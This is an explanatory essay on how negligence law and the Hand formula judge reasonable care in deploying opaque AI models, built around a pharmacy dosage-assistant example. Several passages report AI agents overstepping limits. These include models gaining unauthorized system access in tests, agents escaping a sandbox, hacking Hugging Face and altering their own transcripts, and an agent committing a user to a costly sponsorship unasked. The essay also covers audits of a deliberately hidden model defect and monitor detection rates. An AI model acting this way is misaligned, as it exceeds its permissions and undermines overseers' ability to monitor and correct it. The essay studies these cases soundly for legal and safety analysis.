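# What counts as reasonable care when deploying an AI model that cannot be inspected

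## Negligence, and what it means for a model to be uninspectable

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people and firms pay for harm caused by their carelessness. Its central test is whether they took *reasonable care*, meaning the care a reasonable person or firm would take against foreseeable harm in the same circumstances. In the United States, judges developed most of this law case by case and state by state. It covers new activities, including artificial intelligence, by default, before any legislature has dealt with them. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan concluded in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to companies that build AI models.

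The reasonable care test is awkward to apply to AI models that cannot be inspected. A court that wants to know whether a bridge builder took care can ask an engineer to check the drawings and calculate the loads. Nobody can do the equivalent for a large AI model, because even experts with access to all its parameters cannot work out from them whether it is safe. A court therefore has to rely on other evidence, most obviously the firm's tests before release and its monitoring afterwards. It is an open question whether a court can judge care from that evidence alone.

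Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a dosage assistant on its website. The chain rents the underlying model from an AI company, sends each customer's question to that company's servers together with instructions the chain wrote, and displays the answer. A patient tells the assistant that she has kidney disease and asks how much of a prescribed medicine to take. The assistant gives the usual adult dose, about twice what is safe for her. She follows the answer and ends up in hospital. The assistant had answered many similar questions correctly, and nobody at either company can say why it got this one wrong.

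The AI company in this invented case is the *developer*, the firm that trains a model and releases it or rents out access to it. The pharmacy chain is the *deployer*, the firm that puts a model to use with customers, staff or the public. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The patient may sue either company or both. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that a negligence claim can be brought against the people who design, test and maintain an AI system, and also against those who make careless use of a system that someone else trained.

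### The elements of negligence

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff has to show that each is more likely true than not. The wording varies by state. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, requires proof that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm.

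*Duty* means that the defendant owed care to the person it hurt. It is rarely disputed in cases of bodily injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty that a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them. The patient's claim against the developer therefore does not fail on the sole ground that she never dealt with it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after heavy use of a role-playing chatbot, a federal court in Florida let a negligence claim go forward. According to the advocacy group Fathom, the court reasoned that the plaintiff had alleged that the developers knew of the dangers and so created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot to the public. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,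 so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

*Damage* means an injury of a kind the law compensates, so carelessness that hurts nobody is not enough. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but owes no damages. Similarly, if the assistant gave a hundred wrong doses and every customer ignored them, nobody would have a negligence claim against the chain. Courts are also much less willing to compensate purely financial or emotional harm than a physical injury like the hospital patient's. Ramakrishnan points out that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauded a consumer, the victim would probably have no negligence claim under existing doctrine.

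*Causation* requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. The assistant's answer plainly led to the overdose, but the patient must also connect her injury to what the company failed to do. If the company should have run a set of test questions, but no reasonable set would have exposed this error, then skipping the test did not cause her injury. A defendant might also argue that the model acted on its own and so broke the causal link. Choi thinks this argument is weak, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is responsible as long as it should have foreseen the general kind of harm. A 2025 California statute goes further and bars defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

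The remaining element is *breach*, where AI causes the most trouble. A breach is conduct that falls below the *standard of care*, the level of conduct a court requires of a defendant in a given case. The standard is objective, so a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver owe the same care on the road. Choi would likewise hold a hobbyist who builds a model to what a reasonably prudent model builder knows. Ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, although nobody has to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. Taking a risk is not always a breach. Fathom observes that driving at night is risky but becomes negligent only with something more, such as speeding down a winding residential road.

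How much more? The best-known answer comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster had adjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat. But the attendant whose job was to look after her had been away for twenty-one hours, nobody noticed the leak, and she sank. The court had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables, which he put into algebra. Omitting a precaution is negligent when

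B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution in money, time and inconvenience. P is the probability of harm without the precaution, and L is the size of the loss if the harm happens. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected harm is $5,000, so a reasonable firm takes the precaution. If it would remove only half of the risk, it is worth $2,500, and the firm should still take it.

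Hand supplied no figures. He used the formula to explain why there could be no fixed rule about absent attendants, because the danger from a loose barge grows in a storm or a crowded harbor, while an attendant cannot stay on board all the time. The Second Circuit held that, in a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it cut the owner's recovery for the sinking to two thirds. It also rejected the argument that tying a barge up properly always excuses leaving it unattended. Harbor workers knew from long experience how often barges break loose, but for a model that nobody can inspect, P, the probability of harm, is the hardest term to estimate.

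### Conduct and product

If the patient sues in negligence, the court judges the chain's conduct in choosing, testing and supervising its assistant, whereas in product liability it judges whether the assistant itself was defective. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* sets out California's two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives. Where liability is strict, a firm must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it was careful. Choi notes that courts now decide most product liability questions by asking what was reasonable, so the two bodies of law overlap more than this contrast suggests.

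American states have not settled whether software is a product. *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025) surveyed all fifty and found that some limit the word "product" to tangible things, some read it more broadly and others leave it undefined. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and imposes strict liability for their defects. A European patient could therefore seek compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

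In California, a negligence claim over software can proceed even when a product liability claim fails. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), the Los Angeles Superior Court held that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube are not products. It dismissed young users' product liability claims over addiction but let their negligence claim proceed. That claim concerned the companies' conduct, including their alleged failure to test the safety of the features they built. In March 2026 a jury in one of these suits, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and YouTube negligent. According to SCOCAblog, the court was wrong about products, since an app is mass-produced and its design is the same for every user. Another California court, in *Neville v. Snap*, refused to dismiss similar claims against Snapchat and called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy".

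The dispute over whether software is a product has also reached chatbots. The National Law Review reports that the *Garcia* court treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. It also reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the suits that a California judge has grouped as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The name of that proceeding does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. *K.G.M.* shows that a plaintiff can lose the argument about products and still win on the defendant's conduct. The pharmacy patient can bring a negligence claim in any state, whether or not its courts treat software as a product.

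### Three meanings of "uninspectable"

In traditional software, a programmer writes the rules. If such a program recommends a double dose, another programmer can find the line of code that caused the error. A modern AI model has no such line. Ramakrishnan describes it as a vast quantity of numbers, called weights, arranged in successive grids. The system converts a question into numbers, multiplies them through the grids and converts the output back into words. Training sets the weights without anyone choosing them one by one. He calls the result "largely opaque to human understanding".

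For the purposes of negligence, a model is *uninspectable* when nobody can reliably predict or certify its behavior by examining its internals, even with access to them. A model can be uninspectable in this sense even though researchers can already interpret parts of what goes on inside it and can learn a great deal about it by asking it questions and recording the answers.

People also call a model a "black box" in largely unrelated situations. The pharmacy chain rents its model and never holds the weights, but having them would hardly help, because they are a very long list of numbers that its staff could not interpret. The developer, which does hold the weights, is in much the same position. It can run, copy and retrain the model, but it cannot certify from the weights that the model will give safe doses.

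A firm may keep its model secret by refusing to let customers, researchers or injured patients see the model, its training data or its test results. A court can order the firm to hand these over, which solves the problem at least for the test results. Secrecy affects what a patient can prove, but breach depends on what the firm knew, or could have found out, when it decided to deploy the model. A firm that had bad test results therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its model was a black box. Only the renter that never holds the weights and the developer that cannot read them face a limit on their own knowledge.

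### What each company could have found out

Firms that cannot certify a model by inspecting its internals rely on three practices. An *evaluation* is a planned test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The chain's pharmacists might write four hundred dosing questions with known answers, some about patients with kidney disease, and count the assistant's mistakes. *Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. A tester might insist that her doctor has approved a double dose and keep pressing until the assistant agrees. *Monitoring* means watching a model's use and behavior after deployment to find problems and act on them. A pharmacist with the authority to switch the assistant off might read a sample of each day's answers.

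With these, the chain could have measured how often the assistant gets doses wrong on the questions its own customers ask, and whether kidney disease, age or body weight makes errors more common. It could have checked whether its own instructions were making things worse, since the developer sees how they work in a pharmacy only if the chain shows it. It could have drawn on the complaints it holds from its branches, and repeated its test each time the developer changed the model.

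Other facts were available only to the developer. It knows what text it trained the model on, what it changed between versions, and which tests it ran but chose not to publish. Most importantly, it hears from its other customers. If a hospital and two insurers had already reported that the model ignores kidney disease, the developer would know of a pattern that no single deployer could see. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a developer is liable if it releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how others might misuse it. The same reasoning applies to an error that its customers have already reported.

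These facts matter even if neither company looked for them. The law treats a defendant as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed, a rule called *constructive knowledge*. A chain that never asked its assistant about kidney disease cannot defend itself by saying that it knew of no errors. It has a better defense about the hospital's report, which it could not have seen. But it could have asked the developer whether other customers had found dosing errors. If the developer had declined to say, the chain would still have had to decide whether to launch without knowing.

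## Whether care can be judged without looking inside the model

The pharmacy chain had to decide whether to launch an assistant that neither it nor the developer could certify as safe. Negligence law leaves room for decisions like that. An employer who hires a delivery driver cannot see inside the applicant's head either. It can check the license and driving record, arrange a test drive and follow up complaints. If the driver later runs someone over, a claim for negligent hiring or supervision turns on what those checks showed, or would have shown if the employer had made them. The argument for judging the deployer of an uninspectable model in the same way goes as follows:

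1. Negligence law judges conduct by what the defendant knew or should have known.
2. Testing and monitoring can reveal the risks that matter.
3. Courts can tell adequate testing from inadequate testing.
4. So a deployer that tests adequately and acts on the results has taken reasonable care.

Only the opening premise is settled law. Whether tests reveal the risks that matter is a question of fact, and the answer may be yes for a dosage assistant and no for a program with unrestricted access to a company's bank account. The conclusion also holds only if the deployer acts on the results. If the chain finds the kidney error in testing and launches anyway, it does so knowing of the danger, and its test report becomes the plaintiff's best evidence.

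The comparison with a driver makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. People resemble one another, so an examiner can learn a lot about a driver from an hour on the road. A model, however, may get a hard question about chemotherapy right and an easy one about painkillers wrong. A faulty model also makes the same mistake in every branch on the same day. These are good reasons to test a model more thoroughly than a driver, but they do not show that a court has to see its internals.

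### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A defendant is liable only for harm it could have foreseen. In *Acting with AI*, a proposal about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software), Yao (2026) accepts that a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce in answer to a new question. Yao also cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when the individual instances are not. Yao thinks this is enough to show that a developer owes some care, though it does not help a court divide the blame among several parties.

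The Second Circuit reasoned at the same level of generality in the barge case. Crews were constantly shifting barges in a hurry, so the court found it "not beyond reasonable expectation" that somebody would do the job badly. It did not ask whether the *Anna C*'s owner could have predicted a mistake by that particular deckhand that afternoon, and it never settled whether the barge's ropes slipped or snapped.

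Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the class of harm. "AI models make mistakes" is foreseeable, but it covers every injury, and a firm could act on it only by giving up the technology. "The assistant may overlook a condition that changes the safe dose" is narrow enough to act on. Any pharmacist could quickly name kidney disease and pregnancy as such conditions, and the firm could then test the assistant with questions about each.

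Developers' own publications make it hard to argue that some kinds of harm were unforeseeable. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, so it could hardly argue that nobody foresaw conduct of this kind. A deployer that gave such a model broad access to its network would also have trouble arguing this, because system cards are public.

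Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a firm is held to what it should have known, so it has a duty to investigate foreseeable harms, though the law does not fix how much it must search. A sensible firm keeps searching as long as further searching costs less than the harm it is likely to uncover, and it searches harder after a near miss. The chain's pharmacists could write the kidney questions in a week, so the chain should have had them do it, but it did not need to read all the research on language models. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, proposes extending the duty with a central database of AI failures. A firm could no longer plead ignorance of a failure once the database had recorded it often enough.

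Constructive knowledge also has limits that protect the deployer. A court looks at what the firm could have known when it made its decision. If no reasonable test would have caught an error in March, harm to a patient in May does not make the March launch careless, although keeping the assistant running after May is a new decision. Facts in weights that nobody can interpret fall outside constructive knowledge because reasonable care would not have revealed them. The firm is still answerable for what it could have learned in other ways, such as testing.

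### Evidence about tests and evidence about testers

Researchers can check whether testing reveals the risks that matter by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In a blind exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a model with a hidden defect and gave it to four teams who did not know what the defect was. Three teams found it. The team that failed had only the access an ordinary customer buys, and could not see the weights or the training data. This result is worrying for deployers, because the pharmacy chain has no better access than that team had. But the researchers had trained their model to conceal its defect, whereas a tester can find the kidney error just by asking about kidneys.

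The effectiveness of monitoring can also be measured without interpreting a model's weights. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after each response, prompts Anthropic's model Claude for a short safety assessment of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. However, the detection rates were measured against another automated classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed.

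An incident in July 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring was not running at the time. If OpenAI is right, the missing precaution resembles the missing attendant on the *Anna C*, who would have noticed the leak in time to call for help. But OpenAI was assessing its own system, and the agents had looked into ways of altering their transcripts. METR, an outside evaluator, found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

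To tell good testing from bad, courts need a different kind of evidence, about the testers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. In October it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, but a jury can understand a comparison of whether a firm's testers found at least as much as motivated outsiders did. The pharmacy chain could run a similar test on a small scale by inserting fifty wrong doses into the transcripts its pharmacists review and counting how many they catch.

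### The Hand formula applied to the pharmacy

Suppose the assistant handles one million conversations a year and causes one injury per 100,000, and that each injury costs $200,000. The expected loss is ten injuries a year, or $2 million. The chain can halve that loss by spending $300,000 a year to test the assistant on dosing questions and repair the faults it finds. A reasonable firm would spend $300,000 to save $1 million, so a chain that skips the testing is negligent. Monitoring would cost $400,000 and save $500,000, half of the remaining loss, so the chain has to do that too.

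Two or three injuries a year remain, with an expected loss of $500,000. A study of the model's internals that cost $3 million and reduced this loss by a tenth would save $50,000, so the chain may leave it out. The chain could also replace the model with a readable program, whose dosing rules a pharmacist has written and can check line by line. Assume that this program would prevent all the remaining injuries but handle far fewer questions, costing the chain and its customers $5 million worth of service. The chain may reject this option too, since the lost service would cost ten times what the program saves.

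If the assistant answers questions about more dangerous drugs and the average injury costs $4 million, every saving is twenty times larger.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Saving at $200,000 per injury | Saving at $4 million per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and repair | $300,000 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring, after testing | $400,000 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Study of internals, after both | $3 million | $50,000 | $1 million |
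| Readable replacement, after both | $5 million | $500,000 | $10 million |

$10 million of risk now remains after testing and monitoring, so the chain must switch to the readable program. Studying the model's internals still costs more than it saves. With two and a half injuries left each year, the switch becomes compulsory once the average injury costs more than $2 million. The conclusion that a deployer who tests and acts on the results has taken reasonable care therefore holds only if no other precaution, including a more readable system, would save more than it costs.

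The table shows what each precaution adds to those before it. If monitoring cost $600,000, it would be worth buying for a chain that did no testing, because it would save $1 million. A chain that had already tested and repaired its assistant could reasonably decline, because monitoring would save it only $500,000.

Real firms would have to estimate these figures, but P is easier to estimate than the model's opacity suggests. A firm cannot measure an injury rate of one in 100,000 with a few hundred test questions, but dangerous answers are much more common than injuries, because most customers who receive one notice it or check with somebody. If one conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous answer, and one such answer in a hundred leads to an injury, the injury rate is one in 100,000 conversations. The chain can estimate how often the model gives dangerous answers by testing it, and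 can use complaints and hospital reports to learn something about how often those answers cause injuries.

B is often the cost of staff time. The misuse monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe has a false-positive rate of 1%. A monitor for dosing errors with the same rate would send about 10,000 harmless conversations a year to the chain's pharmacists. At $40 a review, this would cost $400,000 a year.

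The calculation is different for the developer, because one study of the model's internals serves every customer who rents the model. If a hundred chains of this size rent it, the $3 million study saves each of them $50,000, or $5 million in all, so the developer should pay for it even though no single chain should. Htin makes a related argument from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Htin thinks this is usually the developer, who can build in interpretability features once, during training, and spare every customer the cost of supervising a black box. Htin offers no figures, and the argument assumes that such features exist and work.

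### Leaving the model on the shelf

The calculation so far is based on the chain running some kind of assistant, which it doesn't have to do. Customers used to ask a pharmacist, and a critic can argue that a firm that can't certify a model should not let patients use it.

Not deploying is a precaution, and its burden is the value of the service that customers and the firm give up. Suppose the assistant is worth $8 million a year to them. If injuries cost $200,000 each, closing it down once testing and monitoring are in place would sacrifice $8 million to save $500,000 in injury costs. If they cost $4 million each, closing it down would save $10 million, and the chain would have to do so if the readable program did not offer the same protection for $5 million.

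A firm can also withhold only part of a service, which is often the better option. Suppose one conversation in fifty concerns kidney disease, and these conversations cause half the remaining injuries. If the assistant's value is $8 a conversation, sending all 20,000 of them to a pharmacist gives up at most $160,000. It saves $250,000 even at the lower injury cost, so the chain should do it. The chain can learn which conversations to divert only by testing.

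In practice, a patient would struggle to win by arguing that the chain should not have used an assistant at all. Courts in negligence cases usually examine how carefully a defendant did something, and rarely whether it should have done it at all. A jury looking at one injured patient would also find it hard to weigh the benefits to everyone else. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage of negligence that courts can consider benefits to people other than the defendant, which stricter liability might suppress. The argument against deploying is stronger when a safer substitute is available or when the danger is out of proportion to the benefit. Developers sometimes hold models back. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to delay the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities.

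Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the concern that negligence may not be an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In the pharmacy example, one or two patients a year still end up in hospital even after the chain has tested and monitored its assistant and diverted the kidney conversations, and they recover nothing in negligence. This is a serious argument for insurance or European-style strict liability, but it does not show that the chain was careless, because negligence law has never required anyone to reduce a risk to zero.

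### Whether the burden has any definite size

Htin doubts that the Hand formula can work for a black box, because B, the burden of precaution, has no definite value. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool to find tumors that doctors cannot see. The obvious precaution is for a doctor to verify each finding, but the tool relies on faint correlations between pixels that human eyes cannot detect. Htin concludes that the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". The formula then either breaks down or always clears the hospital of blame, since no expected harm exceeds an infinite burden. The developer would likewise have to debug billions of parameters until the model never errs in an unusual case. Htin expects courts without a usable B to infer from the accident that somebody must have left out a precaution.

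The burden of taking care is easier to assess once someone names a particular precaution. In the barge case, the Second Circuit considered the burden of keeping an attendant aboard during working hours, not of preventing every possible breakaway. The hospital's doctors may be unable to check a finding by eye, but the hospital can run the tool on old scans of patients whose later diagnoses it has on file and count the errors. This takes only a limited amount of staff time and computing. Naming the precaution also guards against hindsight, because the plaintiff has to show that it was worth taking given what was known before the accident. A plaintiff who cannot name a precaution worth taking loses, which is the correct result in a system based on fault.

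Htin's own remedy is close to this reply. It replaces the abstract burden with processes that a court can verify and whose costs it can estimate. Deployers would have to design human oversight around what people can actually do, and developers would have to show that their systems meet technical standards for robustness. Both would monitor the system after release and report failures.

Htin goes further on one point, arguing that a firm commits a breach if it puts a black box to high-stakes use without providing interpretive aids. These aids are a display that warns when a case falls outside the range of the model's training data, and a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that the model weights most heavily. Such a flat rule is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which an aid matters only if it prevents injuries, and Htin's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that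 these aids would. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a robot toward a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. People who defer to a machine this readily may glance at a saliency map and still follow the model. In the pharmacy case, a line telling kidney patients to confirm the dose with a pharmacist would have been easy to add and might well have kept the patient out of hospital. The chain was probably careless to omit it for that reason, whether or not the line counts as an interpretive aid.

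### What inspection can do so far

This could change if researchers learn to work out what a model computes internally, which is the aim of *interpretability*. As interpretability tools improve, a firm taking reasonable care will learn more about its model. A firm that declines to use a working tool has a weaker claim to have taken reasonable care than one that has no such tool.

Tools for looking inside models have improved a good deal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy describes activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, in words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The more accurately it rebuilds them, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method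 on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the activations indicated that the model had recognized a test, although it had not written so. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the state of Anthropic's interpretability research as of December 3, 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking their mechanisms into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved toward work that could improve safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. It has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for live systems on tools that do this, and its researchers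 use interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve practical problems.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories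 knows whether its techniques carry over to their unpublished designs. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to predict what the whole model will tell a kidney patient.

No firm can yet certify a model by inspection, so failing to do so is not careless. Failing to use inspection as an additional check could be, at least for developers, because once a company has built a tool, running it on the next model costs far less than inventing it did. If the pharmacy's $3 million study became a $20,000 routine check that still removed a tenth of the remaining loss, it would save $25,000 even after the chain had diverted its kidney conversations, and the check would be required under the formula. Choi's exemption for research that is not yet established in practice protects developers for now, but perhaps not for long, since in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Hand was willing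 to find that a whole industry had been slow to adopt a useful device.

Lindsey also argues that developers now catch many problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, and that this may work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, testing and monitoring from outside will reveal fewer of the risks that matter, while inspecting the model's internals becomes more practical.

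The chain only rents its model, so it cannot run these tools itself. It can ask the developer whether it runs them and what they found, and it can choose a different developer if the answer is poor. A hospital or bank that downloads an open model has the weights, so it has less excuse for not running the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models.

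### Judging the design

Yao would spare courts the dispute over internals and much of the dispute over test results. Interpretability, in Yao's view, cannot bear the weight that a tort case would put on it, and most judges and jurors lack the expertise to decide whether a model's outputs were reasonable. The "Reasonable Agent Standard" that Yao proposes for developers of AI agents looks at whether they built in certain features. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together: they fit their plans to each other's, respond to what the other does and share the relevant knowledge. An AI agent can give the impression of doing this without really doing it, so Yao would have its design enforce some of the same discipline through four features:

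- *Constraint verification gates*: before any high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or financially significant, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for the user's approval.
- *Epistemic transparency*: when a user might rely on the agent's recommendation for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- *Runtime grounding*: during long or sensitive tasks, the system periodically checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user wanted.
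- *Forensic logging*: the developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

In one of Yao's examples, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A court can check the code, the interface and the logs for an approval step before a commitment of that size, without knowing the model's error rates or understanding its internals. Such steps are already available, since some coding agents ask permission before they edit files or run commands. But Yao objects that these steps guard against technical risks and may not occur at the points that matter legally, such as before a large payment or an accusation against a third party.

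The standard fits the pharmacy less well. The dosage assistant only answers questions, so an approval step would add little, and a display of sources and uncertainty would be more useful. Suppose the chain's assistant had such a display, and it showed 95% confidence beside the double dose. The display would have made the patient more likely to follow the answer. To discover that the display fails for kidney patients, somebody has to ask the assistant about kidney patients and compare its confidence with its accuracy.

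Yao acknowledges part of this problem, noting that users may approve every request out of habit and that uncertainty displays may overload them instead of helping them judge when to trust the system. The standard therefore needs experiments before anyone can say that it works. A court could still use the four features as a list of precautions that a plaintiff can readily identify and price. The Hand formula also requires knowing how much harm each precaution prevents, which the court would have to learn from tests.

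## The comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Medicine offers the most familiar precedent for relying on tests instead of understanding. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, but not how it works. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe gives the example of metformin, a widely used treatment for type 2 diabetes, which was approved and went off patent before anyone had established its mechanism. When Schering-Plough launched ezetimibe, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the company could say little more about how it worked than that it seemed to act on some transport protein in the gut wall. Regulators approved both drugs because trials had shown that they worked and were acceptably safe.

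If a drug company can act carefully without knowing why its pill works, the pharmacy chain can surely act carefully without knowing why its assistant usually gives the right dose. In some respects the chain has the easier job, because it can put thousands of questions to the assistant without endangering anybody, and a pharmacist can see from the transcript whether an answer was wrong. A drug company has to test its pill on people, and when one of them has a heart attack, its researchers cannot tell from that patient alone whether the drug was responsible.

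### London's argument and its critics

The philosopher Alex John London developed this argument in 2019. London observes that engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes at work in it. Doctors rarely have this knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations, on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing provides a better reason to rely on a system than an explanation does. Less accurate models miss more diagnoses, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice"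 unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

London accepts this provided that hospitals use a system only for the decisions on which it has been validated, much as a drug's label lists the illnesses it treats. They should also compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures results patients care about, and keep auditing it afterwards.

One of London's examples shows how much depends on those conditions. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die than average. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. London correctly points out that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care. But this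 pattern would have improved the model's score on an accuracy test using the same hospital records. The researchers became worried because they could see the pattern and knew some medicine. Otherwise, they would have needed a trial of real admission decisions to find the problem.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) concede that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but argue that it leaves open whether doctors should prefer an interpretable system when one is available. Their main point is that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its output, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, especially if they find it opaque. They are also skeptical of tools that add an explanation to an opaque model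 afterwards, because the explanation only approximates what the model computes. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate and would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only when no interpretable model can match them.

Most of this is an objection to measuring accuracy alone. A trial that compares patients treated with and without the system would detect the harm that results when doctors ignore it, and London asks for trials of that kind. Rudin's point matters more for negligence, because a readable program that does the job equally well is a specific precaution that a plaintiff can point to. Adjusting a dose for kidney function mostly means following rules and tables. The chain could let the model conduct the conversation and have a conventional program look up the dose. If that was cheap, good test results for the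 model alone would be a poor excuse for not doing it.

Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have taken a position between the two. The Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem* reports on a 2024 meeting about using AI to develop drugs. One official compared unexplainable models with SSRIs, antidepressants that block the reuptake of serotonin. Researchers do not know how that relieves depression. Another official, Hussein Ezzeldin, said that a model nobody understood would be "a hard pill to swallow" as the only evidence for a claim, but that agreement between its output and existing data would count as some validation.

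### What a drug trial establishes

*Phases of an investigation*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), describes the three phases in which drug companies generally test a drug. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 80 people to learn how the body processes it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and identifies common short-term side effects. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and gives the company and the FDA a basis for weighing benefits against risks and writing the label. The FDA notes that most safety data come from Phase 3, because the smaller studies can miss less common side effects.

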